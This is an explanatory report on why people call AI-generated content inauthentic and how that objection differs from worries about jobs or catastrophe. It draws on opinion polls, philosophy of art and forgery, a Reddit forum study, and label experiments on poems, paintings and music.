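# Why people object to AI-generated content as inauthentic, and how that differs from fears about jobs or catastrophe

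## Public unease about AI and how it is measured

AI-generated content is text, images, audio or video that a generative AI model has produced wholly or in large part. Such a model is a program that has learned from very large collections of existing works how to produce new ones on request. Some people ask for this content by using chatbots. Pew Research Center (2026), a nonpartisan polling organization, surveyed 5,119 US adults in February and found that about half were using them. People also come across AI-generated content without asking for it, in a product review, a song in a playlist, a photograph in a social media feed or an email from a colleague. Often nothing identifies it as AI-generated, so people have to guess.

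Many people object to AI-generated content, and public debate tends to mix their objections with broader fears about AI, so this section distinguishes three worries. The authenticity objection is to content because of who or what made it, or because it is presented as something it is not. A woman who learns that a friend's condolence message came from a chatbot may feel cheated, although the words were kind and nobody lost work. Complaints about "slop", a pejorative word for low-quality, mass-produced content, often accompany this objection. The job worry is that AI will remove work, lower pay or concentrate wealth. An illustrator has this worry when a regular client starts generating book covers instead of commissioning them. The catastrophe worry is that AI will escape human control or cause death or disaster on a very large scale. A parent has this worry when they read a news story about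 "rogue" AI agents and wonder whether anyone could stop a more capable one.

The best-known polls on AI do not separate these worries. They measure a general mood, and in the United States that mood has darkened.

### General opinion in the United States

Since 2021, Pew Research Center has asked samples of US adults whether "the increased use of artificial intelligence (AI) in daily life" makes them feel more excited than concerned, more concerned than excited, or equally both. According to Pew's question sheet, half the respondents see "excited" first and half see "concerned" first, so that the order favors neither. The table gives the results, in percent, from Pew's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026).

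| Year | More concerned | Equally both | More excited | More concerned, ages 18–29 | More concerned, ages 50–64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 37 | 45 | 18 | 31 | 41 |
| 2022 | 38 | 46 | 15 | 29 | 43 |
| 2023 | 52 | 36 | 10 | 42 | 59 |
| 2024 | 51 | 38 | 11 | 39 | 56 |
| 2025 | 50 | 38 | 10 | 47 | 52 |
| 2026 | 52 | 37 | 9 | 55 | 47 |

Nearly all of the overall rise in concern came between 2022 and 2023, as chatbots spread after OpenAI released ChatGPT in late November 2022. The timing suggests a link, but Pew did not ask respondents why they were concerned. Overall concern has hardly changed since 2023, but it rose from 42% to 55% among adults under 30, a majority for the first time, and fell from 59% to 47% among people aged 50 to 64.

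Pew's 2021 and 2026 questions were not worded exactly the same. Roser (2026), in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, notes that in 2021 Pew opened with a short definition and referred to "artificial intelligence computer programs". Pew still treats the results as one trend, and the change in wording seems unlikely to account for a fifteen-point shift.

In a second series of surveys, Bentley University and the polling company Gallup ask whether AI does more harm than good, more good than harm, or equal amounts of both. According to Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026), the "more harm" share fell from 40% in 2023 to 31% in 2025, then rose to 39% in 2026. Pew's figures for the same years did not dip. This may be because the questions differ. A person can judge that AI does about as much good as harm and still feel uneasy about having more of it around. The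 two series agree on young adults. Among those aged 18 to 29, Gallup's "more harm" share rose from 27% in 2024 to 36% and then 47%, and the share who do not trust businesses at all to use AI responsibly rose from 29% to 41% in one year.

The share of people who say AI does more good than harm depends heavily on whether a poll offers a middle answer. When Gallup offered one, 52% of respondents chose it and 9% said AI does more good than harm. Quinnipiac University asks people to choose between more harm and more good in their own day-to-day lives. In September 2026, Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reported 53% for harm and 34% for good, with 13% offering no opinion. The harm figure had been 55% in March, 11 points higher than the previous April, according to Bloomberg's *More Than Half of US Says AI Likely to Harm Them* (2026). But when Roser compared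 five differently worded surveys, negative answers outnumbered positive ones in all of them.

### Opinion in other countries

Opinion of AI is more favorable elsewhere, though how much more depends on the question asked. *Adults worldwide feel more positive on AI, poll finds* (Chalfant, 2026) reports that in 34 of the 37 countries Gallup polled, more adults expressed positive feelings about AI than negative ones. In 25 of them, most adults who had heard of AI expected it to improve their daily lives. *AI Optimism Globally Widespread Despite Uneven Use* (Diego-Rosell, 2026) adds that worry is high in Western countries.

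Pew asked adults in 25 countries a question it had also put to Americans, whether they were more concerned or more excited about AI (Poushter, Fagan and Corichi, 2025, *Concern and excitement about AI*). In the median country, 34% were more concerned, 16% were more excited and 42% felt both equally. About half of adults were mainly concerned in the United States, Italy, Australia, Brazil and Greece. *Americans lead the world in AI anxiety* (Axios, 2025) highlighted the countries at the low end, South Korea at 16% and India at 19%. According to the Economics Observatory, excitement exceeded concern only in Israel and South Korea. A year later, *Globally, More People Expect AI to Cause Job Loss Than Growth* (Lippert, 2026) reported that concern was growing in some places and was especially widespread in high-income countries.

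The two polling organizations did not survey the same countries in the same year, but part of the gap probably comes from the question format. While preparing its 2026 World Poll, Gallup tested an either/or question about whether AI made people "more hopeful or more worried". *How Gallup Developed Global Survey Questions About AI* (Lau and Nugroho, 2026) describes how test participants resisted the choice. One Indian participant called herself "70% hopeful and 30% worried". Gallup replaced the item with separate yes/no questions about each feeling, so one person can report both. Such mixed feelings are common. In 2025 international data published in the yearly AI Index from Stanford University's institute for human-centered AI (Stanford HAI, 2026), 59% of respondents expected AI products to do more good than harm, and 52% said the same products made them nervous.

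National averages also hide how much people in the same country disagree. *Public Comfort and Concern with Artificial Intelligence* (Bautista, Sparkman and Schapiro, 2026) analyzed answers collected in 29 countries in 2024 about job loss, driverless cars and robotic surgery. Differences between countries accounted for only 5 to 7 percent of the variation in attitudes, and differences between individuals in the same country accounted for the rest.

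### What a general question leaves out

In May 2026 a Florida real estate executive, Gloria Caulfield, told a graduating class that AI "is the next Industrial Revolution", and the crowd booed. Axios' *An AI hate wave is here* (2026) reported the booing alongside fears about jobs, electricity prices, the environment and the further enrichment of the wealthy. The graduates could have been reacting to any of these, or to a dislike of machine-written essays and machine-made pictures, which is not on that list. Pew's 52% figure likewise shows that people are concerned, but not what they are concerned about.

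Lau and Nugroho's test interviews show that a single survey answer can hide several different feelings about AI. Their interviewers spoke with 48 people in Colombia, India, South Africa and the United Kingdom. One South African was proud of ChatGPT, which he called the fifteenth employee of his company. He was also uneasy about job losses in his country, and afraid: "This thing is gonna kill us". Whichever answer he chose to Pew's question, a reader of the results could not tell that he was worried about jobs or catastrophe. Other participants distinguished their own prospects from everyone else's. A British participant, for example, was not so worried personally, but worried about people early in their careers.

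The word "AI" also makes opinion hard to measure. Participants mostly took it to mean chatbots and left out search tools, smart home devices and business software; some South Africans used "ChatGPT" as the name for all of it. But opinions differ by use. Someone might welcome AI in a hospital and loathe it in a love letter, and a general question can't record that difference. Bautista and colleagues found that Americans worried more than the international average about driverless cars and job displacement, but were close to the average on robotic surgery.

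### Four kinds of evidence

Getting behind the general figure takes other methods, and researchers have four main ones.

A closed-list survey, which gives respondents ready-made answers to choose from, is the cheapest method to run on a large scale. With a good sample it shows what share of a population accepts each answer, and repeating it shows change. But respondents can only choose answers the pollster thought of. In September 2026 Quinnipiac asked which concerned people more, humans using AI to harm humanity or autonomous AI agents doing so. 52% chose humans and 33% chose agents. A respondent whose chief complaint was fake reviews had no suitable answer. It is also easy to agree with a concern that the pollster suggests. In the same poll 73% were very or somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. This shows that the worry about catastrophe makes sense to most Americans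 once someone raises it, but not how many would have raised it themselves.

Some surveys ask an open-ended question. Respondents write what bothers them in their own words, and researchers sort the answers into categories and count them. This picks up objections that pollsters did not anticipate, and it measures what comes to mind first. But answers are often only a few words long, and researchers have to interpret them. "It's fake" might refer to a fabricated video, an insincere message or a picture that took no skill. A person with several worries may also write down only one, perhaps the one in that week's news, so a low count for an objection does not prove that few people hold it.

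Label experiments test people's reactions instead of asking for their opinions. Researchers take one item, such as a poem, and randomly assign readers to two groups. One group is told that a person wrote it, the other that AI did, and both rate it. Suppose the ratings average 5.8 out of 7 under the human label and 5.1 under the AI label. Because the poem is identical and the groups were random, the label caused the 0.7 difference, give or take sampling error. A drop in ratings or trust when people learn that AI was involved is called a disclosure penalty. No survey can isolate the effect of believed origin this cleanly. However, researchers can't tell from the ratings alone why the label lowered them. Readers might feel that a poem needs a poet behind it, assume that AI verse is bad, or resent what AI is doing to writers' incomes. The last of these is a worry about jobs, but it would look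 the same in the data as an objection about authenticity. The size of the penalty may also differ on most of the internet, where labels are easier to miss than in the experiment.

Researchers use thematic analysis to study the reasons people give for their views. They collect interviews or online posts, tag each passage with a short description of its point, and group the tags into broader themes, usually going over the material several times. This shows how people connect one complaint to another and what they do and don't object to. It doesn't show how common a view is in the population. Twenty interviews cannot establish that 40% of a country holds a view, and even a few thousand forum posts come only from people who felt strongly enough to write. Analysts' expectations can also affect how they sort the passages, so careful teams have several people tag the same passages and compare the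 results.

### Samples and sponsors

A poll's figure for "Americans" is only as reliable as the pollster's method of choosing participants. In a probability sample, the pollster selects people at random, and every member of the population has a known chance of selection. Quinnipiac dials randomly generated telephone numbers, while Pew recruits a standing panel, mostly by mailing randomly selected addresses. Pollsters then weight the answers, counting some slightly more than others, so that the sample matches the population in characteristics such as age and education.

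When respondents are selected at random, we can calculate how far chance alone could move a result. For a share near one half, the 95% margin of error in a simple random sample of *n* people is about 0.98/√*n*. With Pew's 3,488 respondents that comes to 1.7 percentage points, and Pew reports 1.8 because weighting adds some uncertainty. The difference can be larger, as in the AP-NORC Center's poll of 2,140 adults, which found that 64% of Americans think AI is developing too fast. The formula gives 2.1 points for that poll, but Labow (2026) reports 2.9 in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*. By this standard, chance could explain Pew's increase from 50% to 52% between 2025 and 2026, but not the rise from 37%. The margin of error is wider for a single age group, which has fewer respondents, and it never covers the effect of question wording.

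Opt-in panels consist of people who signed themselves up, often for small payments. They are quick and cheap, but their results can be badly wrong. Roser gives the example of an opt-in poll in which 20% of Americans under 30 agreed that the Holocaust is a myth, but when Pew put the question to its probability panel, only 3% did. The error is not always this large. YouGov, which uses an opt-in panel, found in May 2026 that over 70% of Americans thought AI was advancing too quickly, fairly close to AP-NORC's 64% in September. Still, the Holocaust poll concerned young adults, whose views on AI have lately changed more than those of other age groups, so opt-in figures about them need a second source. Label experiments often use opt-in participants too. This matters less there because random assignment keeps the comparison between the two groups fair, but the size of the penalty may not carry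 over to the general public.

Whoever pays for a survey can usually influence what it asks and which results go in the headline. Google, which sells AI products, reported from its own survey that 33% of Americans were more excited about AI's possibilities than concerned about its risks. Pew's recent figure is 9%. The question format explains the gap without any falsification, since Quinnipiac, which has no AI product to sell, gets a similar 34% for "more good than harm" from a question with no middle answer. A company that wants to show enthusiasm has a reason to prefer that format, and an advocacy group that campaigns against AI has a reason to avoid it. Gallup's World Poll questions on AI come from a partnership with Microsoft, which also sells AI, though Gallup has described how it tested and changed them. Publishing the wording is the best protection because it lets outsiders see which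 answers respondents could give. The organizations behind all five surveys in Roser's comparison published their wording in full.

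## What people mean when they call content inauthentic

People use "inauthentic" in several ways, so survey answers about it can be hard to interpret even when the question is published. They apply the word to a song because a program composed it (origin), to a thank-you note because nobody felt thankful (sincerity), to a dating profile because the person in it does not exist (deception), and to a news photograph because the event never happened (falsity). A single item can provoke all four complaints, but each can also arise alone, and they have different remedies.

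### The four complaints

The complaint about origin is that a machine made the content. A reader who dislikes a poem for this reason wanted a human to have written it, and may still dislike it after learning that the publisher labeled it as AI-generated and that every line is true.

The complaint about sincerity is that nobody means what the content says. We normally take words to express what their apparent author thinks, feels or has experienced, so "I'm so sorry about your mother" is hollow if the sender felt nothing. People made the same complaint about form letters and corporate apologies long before chatbots. A message written with AI can still be sincere, as when a friend who is lost for words asks a chatbot for suggestions and chooses the sentence that expresses what they feel.

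Deception is intentionally causing someone to hold a false belief, for example that a person wrote a post. So someone who overlooks a clear label and takes an AI-generated picture for a photograph has made a mistake, but nobody has deceived them. An honest label usually resolves the complaint about deception but does not address the other three.

Content is factually false when what it states or shows is untrue, whoever made it and whatever they intended. A news site might label a summary of a court case as AI-written and believe it to be accurate, yet still report the wrong verdict, an error it can remedy with a correction. Deceptive content, by contrast, can be accurate in every detail, such as a truthful article published under the name of a reporter who does not exist.

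Low quality is different from all four. A clumsy poem can still be human, heartfelt and honest. The philosopher Harry Frankfurt observes in *On Bullshit* that a fake may be an exact copy of the real thing, and no worse in any other way. What is wrong with a counterfeit banknote is how someone made it. Some companies nonetheless use "inauthentic" to mean low quality. In July 2025 YouTube renamed its "repetitious content" policy, which bars such videos from earning money, to "inauthentic content", and said that it covers repetitive or mass-produced videos. According to PPC Land's *YouTube clarifies inauthentic content policy changes*, the company confirmed that creators could still use AI tools. A thoughtful AI-generated film can therefore be acceptable under YouTube's policy but inauthentic to a viewer who objects to its origin.

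### Kinds of authenticity

Scholars disagreed about the word "authentic" well before generative AI. The philosopher Denis Dutton (2003), in *Authenticity in Art*, calls it a "dimension word", J. L. Austin's term for a word whose meaning is unclear until we know which aspect of a thing is being discussed. His example is Han van Meegeren, a Dutch artist who forged works by the seventeenth-century painter Johannes Vermeer. Each canvas is a fake Vermeer but an authentic van Meegeren. Dutton therefore suggests asking, "Authentic as opposed to what?"

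Dutton argues that most uses of "authentic" in art fall into two groups. A work has nominal authenticity if people have correctly identified its origin, authorship or history. It has expressive authenticity if it truly expresses the values and beliefs of a person or a society. An AI-generated song labeled as such has nominal authenticity. Listeners who still call it inauthentic must mean something else, perhaps that it expresses nobody's feelings.

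Research on consumers and organizations divides the ground in a similar way. Lehman, O'Connor and colleagues (2019), in *Authenticity*, reviewed 327 articles, mostly from management, psychology and sociology journals, and found three meanings:

- Consistency is a match between a person's or organization's inner values and outward expression. A condolence message from someone who feels no sympathy lacks it.
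- Conformity is a fit with the norms of a category, as when diners ask whether a restaurant serves traditional Thai food. A listener who says that an AI track "isn't real country music" may mean this.
- Connection is a real link to the person, place or time claimed. Wine sold as Barolo has it only if it is Barolo, and a "live recording" of a band that never existed does not have it.

Ordinary people seem to draw similar distinctions. Newman and Smith (2016), in *Kinds of Authenticity*, sorted earlier definitions by the type of thing being judged and the source of information people consult. Building on that work, Newman (2019), in *The Psychology of Authenticity*, proposed three broad kinds of authenticity (historical, categorical and values) and ran two studies to test whether people's own ideas divide the same way. One asked participants how they might assess authenticity, and the other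 measured individuals' sensitivity to different kinds of inauthenticity. Both supported the three-way division. Newman also found that different populations care about different kinds, so two people can agree on all the facts about a song and still disagree about whether it is authentic.

"Inauthentic" can also mean factually inaccurate, a standard use that the discussion above barely covers. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Authenticity* (2014) gives "reliable, accurate representation" as a weaker sense of "authentic" and undisputed origin or authorship as the stronger one. It also describes a personal ideal of being true to oneself, which differs from sincerity, or truthfulness toward others. *Made in the Image of the Creator?* (2026) applies this ideal to people who create with AI. It argues that they feel less authentic because the model's suggestions and corrections come from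 outside them. This is a loss for the maker, whereas the four complaints usually come from the audience.

Silver, Newman and Small (2021) argue in *Inauthenticity aversion* that inauthenticity is more than a lack of authenticity. Someone who knows little about Star Wars is just not much of a fan, but calling someone an "inauthentic Star Wars fan" suggests bad faith. On their account, people see inauthenticity when a claim does not match reality, and they react as they would to a moral offense. A single violation can spoil a product that is good in every other respect.

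"Inauthenticity Aversion" distinguishes three types of violation. Deception is a dishonest or misleading claim. Ulterior motives are selfish reasons for doing something that people ought to do for better ones. Adulteration is making something in the wrong way, such as using machines to produce baked goods and handicrafts that people traditionally make by hand. The paper notes that coming clean can often repair a deception, but a musician who openly admits to writing songs only for fame may still seem inauthentic. Adulteration likewise gives people a reason to object to AI-generated content even when it is honestly labeled, because the label doesn't change how someone made it. However, the paper reviews research on brands, people and products from before ChatGPT. It mentions AI only briefly, in connection with driverless cars and medical diagnosis, and says that adulteration "may" explain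 people's skepticism there.

### The argument over forgery

Philosophers have long argued about whether a work's origin should matter if nobody can see or hear the difference. Their usual test case is the forger van Meegeren, who painted on old canvases and ground his own lapis lazuli for pigment. In 1937 a leading authority on Dutch painting hailed one of his forgeries as Vermeer's masterpiece. Another of his pictures ended up in Hermann Göring's collection, and when the authorities charged him after the Second World War with selling a national treasure to the enemy, he confessed that he had painted it himself.

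A forger's confession does not change the painting itself. The philosopher Alfred Lessing and the writer Arthur Koestler concluded that authenticity has no bearing on a work's aesthetic merit. Koestler thought that a buyer who pays a fortune for an original drawing, but would not want a reproduction that looks the same to them, is confused or a snob. The same reasoning applies to someone who likes a picture until they learn that AI generated it.

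Dutton's 1979 essay *Artistic Crimes* argues that every work of art is the result of a performance. The artist solved problems with limited means, and we can't fully appreciate the result without some idea of what the artist achieved. Dutton imagines a listener, Smith, who is thrilled by a dazzling recording of Liszt's piano studies until a friend tells him that the pianist played at practice speed and engineers sped up the tape. The recording sounds the same, but Smith had been admiring what he thought was the pianist's own speed. Dutton considers forgery one way of misrepresenting achievement. Another is to promise an improvisation and then play a piece prepared in advance, even if every note is the musician's own.

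This is a good argument against passing off an AI-generated picture as hand-painted, but a weaker one against a picture labeled as AI-generated. Dutton would not have minded engineers altering the tempo of recordings, as long as listeners knew what they were hearing and gave credit to the right people. By the same logic, viewers who know that a picture is AI-generated can ask what the person behind it contributed. If that person did not contribute much, viewers have little to admire. The philosopher Kendall Walton, responding to a draft of Dutton's essay, similarly said that making the Grand Canyon would hardly be an achievement for an all-powerful God, because it would be too easy.

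Some teenagers reason similarly. *AI Is Turning Too Human* (2026), a study of how adolescents experience AI, found that they rarely accepted or rejected AI creativity outright. They judged it by whether a person had contributed meaningful effort, expression or authorship.

Dutton goes further and claims that origin is part of the concept of art, so anyone who thinks forgery makes no difference is attacking the idea of art itself. This claim is harder to accept, because a defender of Lessing can grant that Smith was right to admire the pianist less and still hold that the recording sounds as beautiful as before. Dutton also allows that we can enjoy a piece of driftwood for its shape. Achievement matters more in some settings than in others. It is central to a piano recital, but few people listen to a podcast's opening music to admire the composer's skill.

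### Collins's matrix and three Reddit forums

*Stuck in the Turing Matrix*, by the anthropologist Samuel Gerald Collins (2026), is about how people use these ideas in everyday arguments about AI. The title refers to the Turing test, in which an interrogator questions a person and a computer and tries to tell them apart. Collins argues that people now face small versions of this test all the time, and that they are asking both whether something is authentic and whether it is deceptive. Combining these two questions gives a two-by-two matrix. The examples below are themes Collins placed in each cell.

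| | Deceptive | Non-deceptive |
|---|---|---|
| **Inauthentic** | Students cheating on assignments with AI | Daters practicing conversation with a chatbot |
| **Authentic** | Professors designing assignments to deter cheating | Professors writing rules on AI use into a syllabus |

To fill in the matrix, Collins downloaded posts, comments and replies that mentioned AI from three Reddit forums. Software grouped them by pairs of words that often occurred together. Collins then gave a theme to each of the ten largest groups in each forum and placed most of the themes in the matrix.

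Across 8,263 posts from June 2024 to March 2025, members of the "antiwork" forum, which is critical of modern employment, complained that AI would replace them, that they had to correct its mistakes, that employers used it to screen applicants, and that workers saw none of the extra profit. Most of these complaints reflect fears about jobs. A few members hoped AI would give them more free time.

In the "professors" forum (4,426 posts from December 2024 to March 2025), members complained mainly about students handing in AI-written work. They also complained about AI-generated emails and about students who finish their studies without learning to think. They discussed oral exams, in-class writing and other ways to deal with the problem.

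The "dating" forum yielded only 2,716 posts, although these go back to October 2017. People complained about men who used AI to write messages to women, profiles that AI had written or edited, and bots with no person behind them. Some of the older posts are about dating apps' matching algorithms and automated bans, which most people wouldn't call AI-generated content.

The placements are subjective, and Collins concedes that people could debate them. The essay gives no rule for deciding how authentic or deceptive a theme is, and no second person sorted the themes independently. The meaning of "authentic" also shifts. Collins counts AI-generated computer code as inauthentic because forum members said it did not work, which is a complaint about quality. The theme of billionaires using AI to fire workers out of greed appears in the authentic half, but another researcher could easily have put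 it elsewhere or left it out. The dating matrix includes a theme about unemployed people hiding their job status, which need not involve AI.

The study is more useful for understanding how a person's position affects their judgment than for measuring how common each complaint is. Members of the antiwork forum discussed employers using AI to read résumés and applicants using it to write them, and Collins suggests that people judge AI differently when they use it themselves than when someone else uses it in dealing with them.

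Two questions are also too few to separate the four complaints. The matrix has no place for factual errors, and it puts machine-made content in the same row as content that nobody means.

### Five hard cases

When a president reads out a speech written by a staff member, the complaint about origin does not arise, because a person wrote it. If the president has read the draft and agrees with it, the speech is sincere, even though the phrases are someone else's. Most listeners know that presidents employ speechwriters, so there is little deception unless the president claims to have written every word. If a chatbot wrote the same speech and the president announced this, only the origin would change. A listener who thought less of the speech for that reason would be objecting to the machine, or perhaps suspecting that the president took less trouble over it.

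People can object to the origin of a labeled AI song about heartbreak, and many listeners would also call it insincere because no singer's heart was broken. The charge of insincerity is debatable, though, because human performers also sing about heartbreaks they never had, and audiences accept this as a kind of acting. The person who wrote the prompt might also have just been through a divorce and mean every word of the song. The label rules out deception about who made the song, and falsity is hardly an issue because lyrics rarely make factual claims.

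A hotel guest might jot down "quiet room, cold breakfast, friendly desk staff" and ask a chatbot to turn the notes into a review. A machine chose the words, but the guest stayed at the hotel and holds the opinions, so the review is sincere and true as long as the chatbot keeps to the notes. If it turns "friendly" into "the warmest welcome of our lives", the guest no longer quite means it. Whether the review is deceptive depends on what the guest wants readers to believe. A guest who uses AI to save time, as they might use a spelling checker, isn't trying to mislead anyone, but some readers will assume the guest wrote every word and feel cheated if they find out otherwise.

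All four complaints apply to an AI-generated review of a hotel stay that never happened. Even if it describes the pool and the breakfast accurately, the review is false because nobody spent "three lovely nights" there. If the hotel had paid a person to invent the same review, only the complaint about origin would disappear, and readers would be just as misled. A rule against AI-written reviews would therefore fail to address the main problem, and it would also apply to the guest with the notes.

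The last case is human-written spam. A writer might turn out dozens of web articles a day about back pain to attract clicks, without caring whether the advice works. This is close to what Frankfurt calls bullshit, talk produced without concern for the truth. Some of the advice may be correct, but Frankfurt argues that such a writer still misleads us about what he is doing, because we assume he is trying to inform us. The articles are insincere, deceptive in this sense and probably poor, even though no AI was involved. Using a chatbot instead would add the complaint about origin and make the articles cheaper to produce.

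The table applies the four complaints to each case, with low quality in a separate column.

| Case | A machine made it | Nobody means it | It pretends to be something else | It is false to the facts | Low quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ghostwritten speech | No | Only if the speaker does not agree with it | Only if the speaker claims to have written it | Depends on the speech | Depends on the writer |
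| Labeled AI song | Yes | Often, unless someone used it to express a real feeling | No | Rarely relevant | Depends on the song |
| True hotel review, written by AI from the guest's notes | Yes | No, if it keeps to the notes | Only if the guest means to hide the use of AI | No | Depends on the result |
| AI review of a stay that never happened | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Often well written |
| Human-written spam | No | Yes | Yes, about the writer's purpose | Sometimes | Usually |

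## Art, music and fiction: the value of human origin and effort

When a song, picture or story is honestly labeled as AI-generated, the remaining complaints are mostly about its origin or sincerity. The arts are therefore a good place to find out how much origin alone matters.

### Learning afterwards that AI was involved

In June 2025 Pew Research Center asked 5,023 US adults how they would react to learning that AI had played a part in something. For example, respondents imagined a painting they really liked and said whether they would like it more, like it less or feel the same if they found out AI had made it. The table gives the percentages for all seven scenarios, as reported in Pew's *From political speeches to songs, how would Americans react*.

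| What people learn | React negatively | No change |
|---|---|---|
| AI helped a political candidate write a speech they liked | 71 | 25 |
| AI will decide whether they get a loan | 57 | 35 |
| AI wrote a news article that they found informative | 56 | 36 |
| AI made a painting they liked | 49 | 48 |
| AI recommended their doctor's promising treatment | 45 | 41 |
| The customer service agent was a chatbot | 41 | 53 |
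| AI created a song they liked | 38 | 58 |

People probably had different reasons in each case. The speech question was about whether respondents would like the candidate less, so they may have been judging the candidate's honesty or diligence rather than the speech. The 57% who would feel worse about applying for a loan were presumably worried about errors or unfair treatment rather than insincerity. The painting and the song come closest to testing origin alone, because respondents already like the work and only learn something new about how it was made. Americans split almost evenly on the painting, but most said the news would make no difference for the song.

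Young adults objected much more often than older ones. Among people under 30, 66% would like the painting less, compared with 36% of those aged 65 and over. For the song, the figures were 53% and 26%. White adults were the most likely to say they would like the painting less (54%), followed by Asian (49%), Hispanic (40%) and Black adults (34%). The order was the same for the news article, at 62%, 51%, 44% and 42%. Pew did not ask people for their reasons, so these gaps are hard to explain.

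### What happens when the label changes

Pew's respondents were predicting their own reactions, which people can get wrong. Label experiments measure the reaction directly, and the largest set of them is on creative writing. *The Artificial Intelligence Disclosure Penalty* reports sixteen experiments that Raj, Berg and Seamans ran with 27,491 participants between March 2023 and June 2024. Each participant rated a poem or a piece of prose, usually written by ChatGPT, under a human or an AI label. The AI label lowered ratings by an average of 6.2%, according to Michigan Ross' *Readers Less Favorable Toward AI-Generated Creative Writing, Berg Research Finds*. At that rate, a story that scores 5.0 out of 7 under a human label would score about 4.7 under an AI one.

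The researchers then tried to remove the penalty. They changed the narrator from first to third person, replaced human characters with aliens and robots, asked people to judge coherence instead of artistry, and had them read about AI's emotional abilities first. None of these changes reliably reduced the penalty. Giving the AI a name, a gender and a picture increased it in an experiment with 864 people, but not in two repeats with about 900 people each.

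In their last experiment, Raj and colleagues used five human-written stories that had won prizes in a writing competition, in case readers had been holding poor prose from ChatGPT against AI. The stories' appeal fell by 0.39 points whether readers thought AI had written them or a person had written them using AI.

A penalty of about 6% is easy to miss, even in a large study. One of the sixteen experiments, with 2,755 readers, found that the label reduced enjoyment but had no clear effect on ratings of creativity or quality. *Art-ificial Intelligence* (Raj, Berg and Seamans, 2023), an early version of the same project, concluded that disclosure had no meaningful effect.

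This helps make sense of a newer experiment that found no reliable penalty. In *Know Your Author* (Todasco and Cesare, 2026), 254 American readers each read one of two 200-word stories by the AI model Claude, shown with a human author's name, Claude's name or no name. Average ratings out of 7 were 4.72 with the human name, 4.52 with Claude's and 4.37 with none. The gap between the human and AI labels has a 95% margin of error of about 0.44 points, so the result is compatible with no penalty and also with one twice as large as the average in the sixteen experiments. The researchers excluded another 43 people, 14% of those recruited, who could not correctly recall who the author was supposed to be.

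In *The human-authorship halo* (2025), 556 people compared passages by the French writer Raymond Queneau with versions by GPT-4, an OpenAI model. Some saw no labels, some saw correct labels and some saw swapped labels. The human label gave a text an advantage of 13.7 percentage points, whether Queneau or GPT-4 had written it.

Dibia (2026), in *Is This Book AI-Generated?*, summarizes an experiment in which 565 participants rated identical paintings lower for liking, beauty, novelty and meaning when they were labeled as AI-made. Alwin de Rooij's meta-analysis, *Bias Against Artificial Intelligence in Visual Art*, pools the results of many earlier experiments. The AI label had a moderate effect on how much meaning, skill and creativity people saw in a work, and small effects on liking, beauty and basic perceptions such as color. Results varied widely between studies, and de Rooij doubts that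 the bias is a fixed feature of how people see art.

De Rooij also found that older participants marked AI art down more than younger ones, the reverse of Pew's age gap. This may be partly because the meta-analysis covers experiments published up to September 2024, and young Americans have become much more concerned about AI since then. The two methods also measure different things. A 22-year-old who tells a pollster that she would like a painting less if AI had made it might still rate it highly when she sees it. In an interview for Dolan's (2026) *Bias against AI art is so deep it changes how viewers perceive*, De Rooij says that many of the experiments presented AI as an artist working alone, although artists mostly use it as a material. That framing may make participants think of machines replacing people and so exaggerate the bias. The bias was also stronger in online studies than in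 laboratories and galleries.

The way researchers ask people to judge art can affect the result as much as the label does. *Comparative Designs Reveal Preferences for Human-Generated Rather Than AI-Generated art* (2025) had 250 people rate art on a scale and another 102 choose between two works. The two methods gave conflicting results, and the preference for human art appeared in the choices. A person might give two works the same rating and still prefer one when asked to choose.

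### Blind ratings

Blind ratings, in which people judge a work without knowing who made it, test whether AI output is good enough to please an audience. AI-generated work often does well in these ratings, but people rate it lower when it is labeled as AI-generated.

*The Lovelace Test of Intelligence* (2025) asked people to rate two AI-generated and two human paintings out of 5. The averages were 3.3 and 3.2, too close to show a clear difference. The best-liked picture, at 3.9, and one of the less popular ones, at 3.0, were both AI-generated, so the particular picture mattered more than its origin. Four pictures are too few to compare AI and human art in general.

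In a much larger test, which began on a blog in late 2024, more than eleven thousand readers guessed which of 50 pictures were made by people and which 26 were AI-generated. They were right about 61% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing. *Beauty Is Human* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) analyzed the answers of the 9,152 who also named and judged a favorite. These respondents judged their favorite to be human-made 77% of the time, while other people judged the same pictures to be human-made only 55% of the time. After adjusting for each person's general habits and each picture's general appearance, being someone's favorite raised the chance of a "human" verdict by 22 percentage points. This held for both AI-generated and human pictures.

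In one survey, many people who disliked AI art in principle liked particular examples of it. Of the 1,106 respondents with the lowest opinion of AI art, 47% chose an AI-generated favorite, and 80% of that group believed a person had made it. One reason people keep a low opinion of AI art after seeing good examples may be that they credit the pictures they love to human artists and the rest to machines. The respondents were volunteers from one blog's readership, and the organizer had removed AI pictures with obvious defects, so the figures would probably differ for the general public and for ordinary AI images.

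The same thing happens with poems. Chen and colleagues reanalyzed an experiment by Porter and Machery in which 230 people read ten poems, five by poets such as Shakespeare and Dickinson and five by ChatGPT, without being told who wrote them. Readers rated ChatGPT's poems higher on average. For each extra point out of 7 that a reader gave a poem, the chance that they thought a human wrote it rose by 11.5 percentage points. Readers gave higher ratings to poems they believed were human than to poems they believed were AI, and the difference was about as large as the effect of explicit labels on other participants' ratings.

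### Music listeners

Experiments on music give less consistent results than those on writing. *Perception of AI-Generated Music* (2025) reviews an early one in which musicians played string quartets composed by people or by a computer, and listeners' beliefs about the composer made no significant difference. In another, listeners rated pieces before and after learning where they came from, and ratings of the AI-generated ones fell. A third found that attributing electronic music to AI had no effect on how much listeners liked it, and the researchers suggested that the genre already sounds like AI. That would fit Pew's finding that most people expect no change in how they feel about a song if they learn that AI made it. If listeners never imagined a person singing to them, learning this would change little.

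Other listeners care a lot when they know a song is AI-generated. *Understanding Listener Perceptions of AI and Human-Composed Music in Emotional Applications* (2025) describes an experiment in which people who knew which songs were AI-generated rated the human-composed ones 80% higher. Those who didn't know preferred the AI songs 66.7% of the time.

Deezer (2025) reported that 97% of people could not tell fully AI-generated music from human music by ear, based on a survey of 9,000 people in eight countries by the streaming service and the polling company Ipsos. In the second edition of the survey, 74% of streaming users thought that their playlists contained no fully AI-generated tracks. Wendel (2026), in *Deezer-Ipsos Survey*, reported that when Deezer checked the libraries of more than 53,000 people who joined from other services in October 2026, nearly 57% had at least one such track.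 The 74% and 57% figures come from different groups of people, and the second includes anyone with even one forgotten AI track. Deezer also promotes itself as the service that detects and labels AI music, so it has a commercial interest in showing that listeners need help identifying it.

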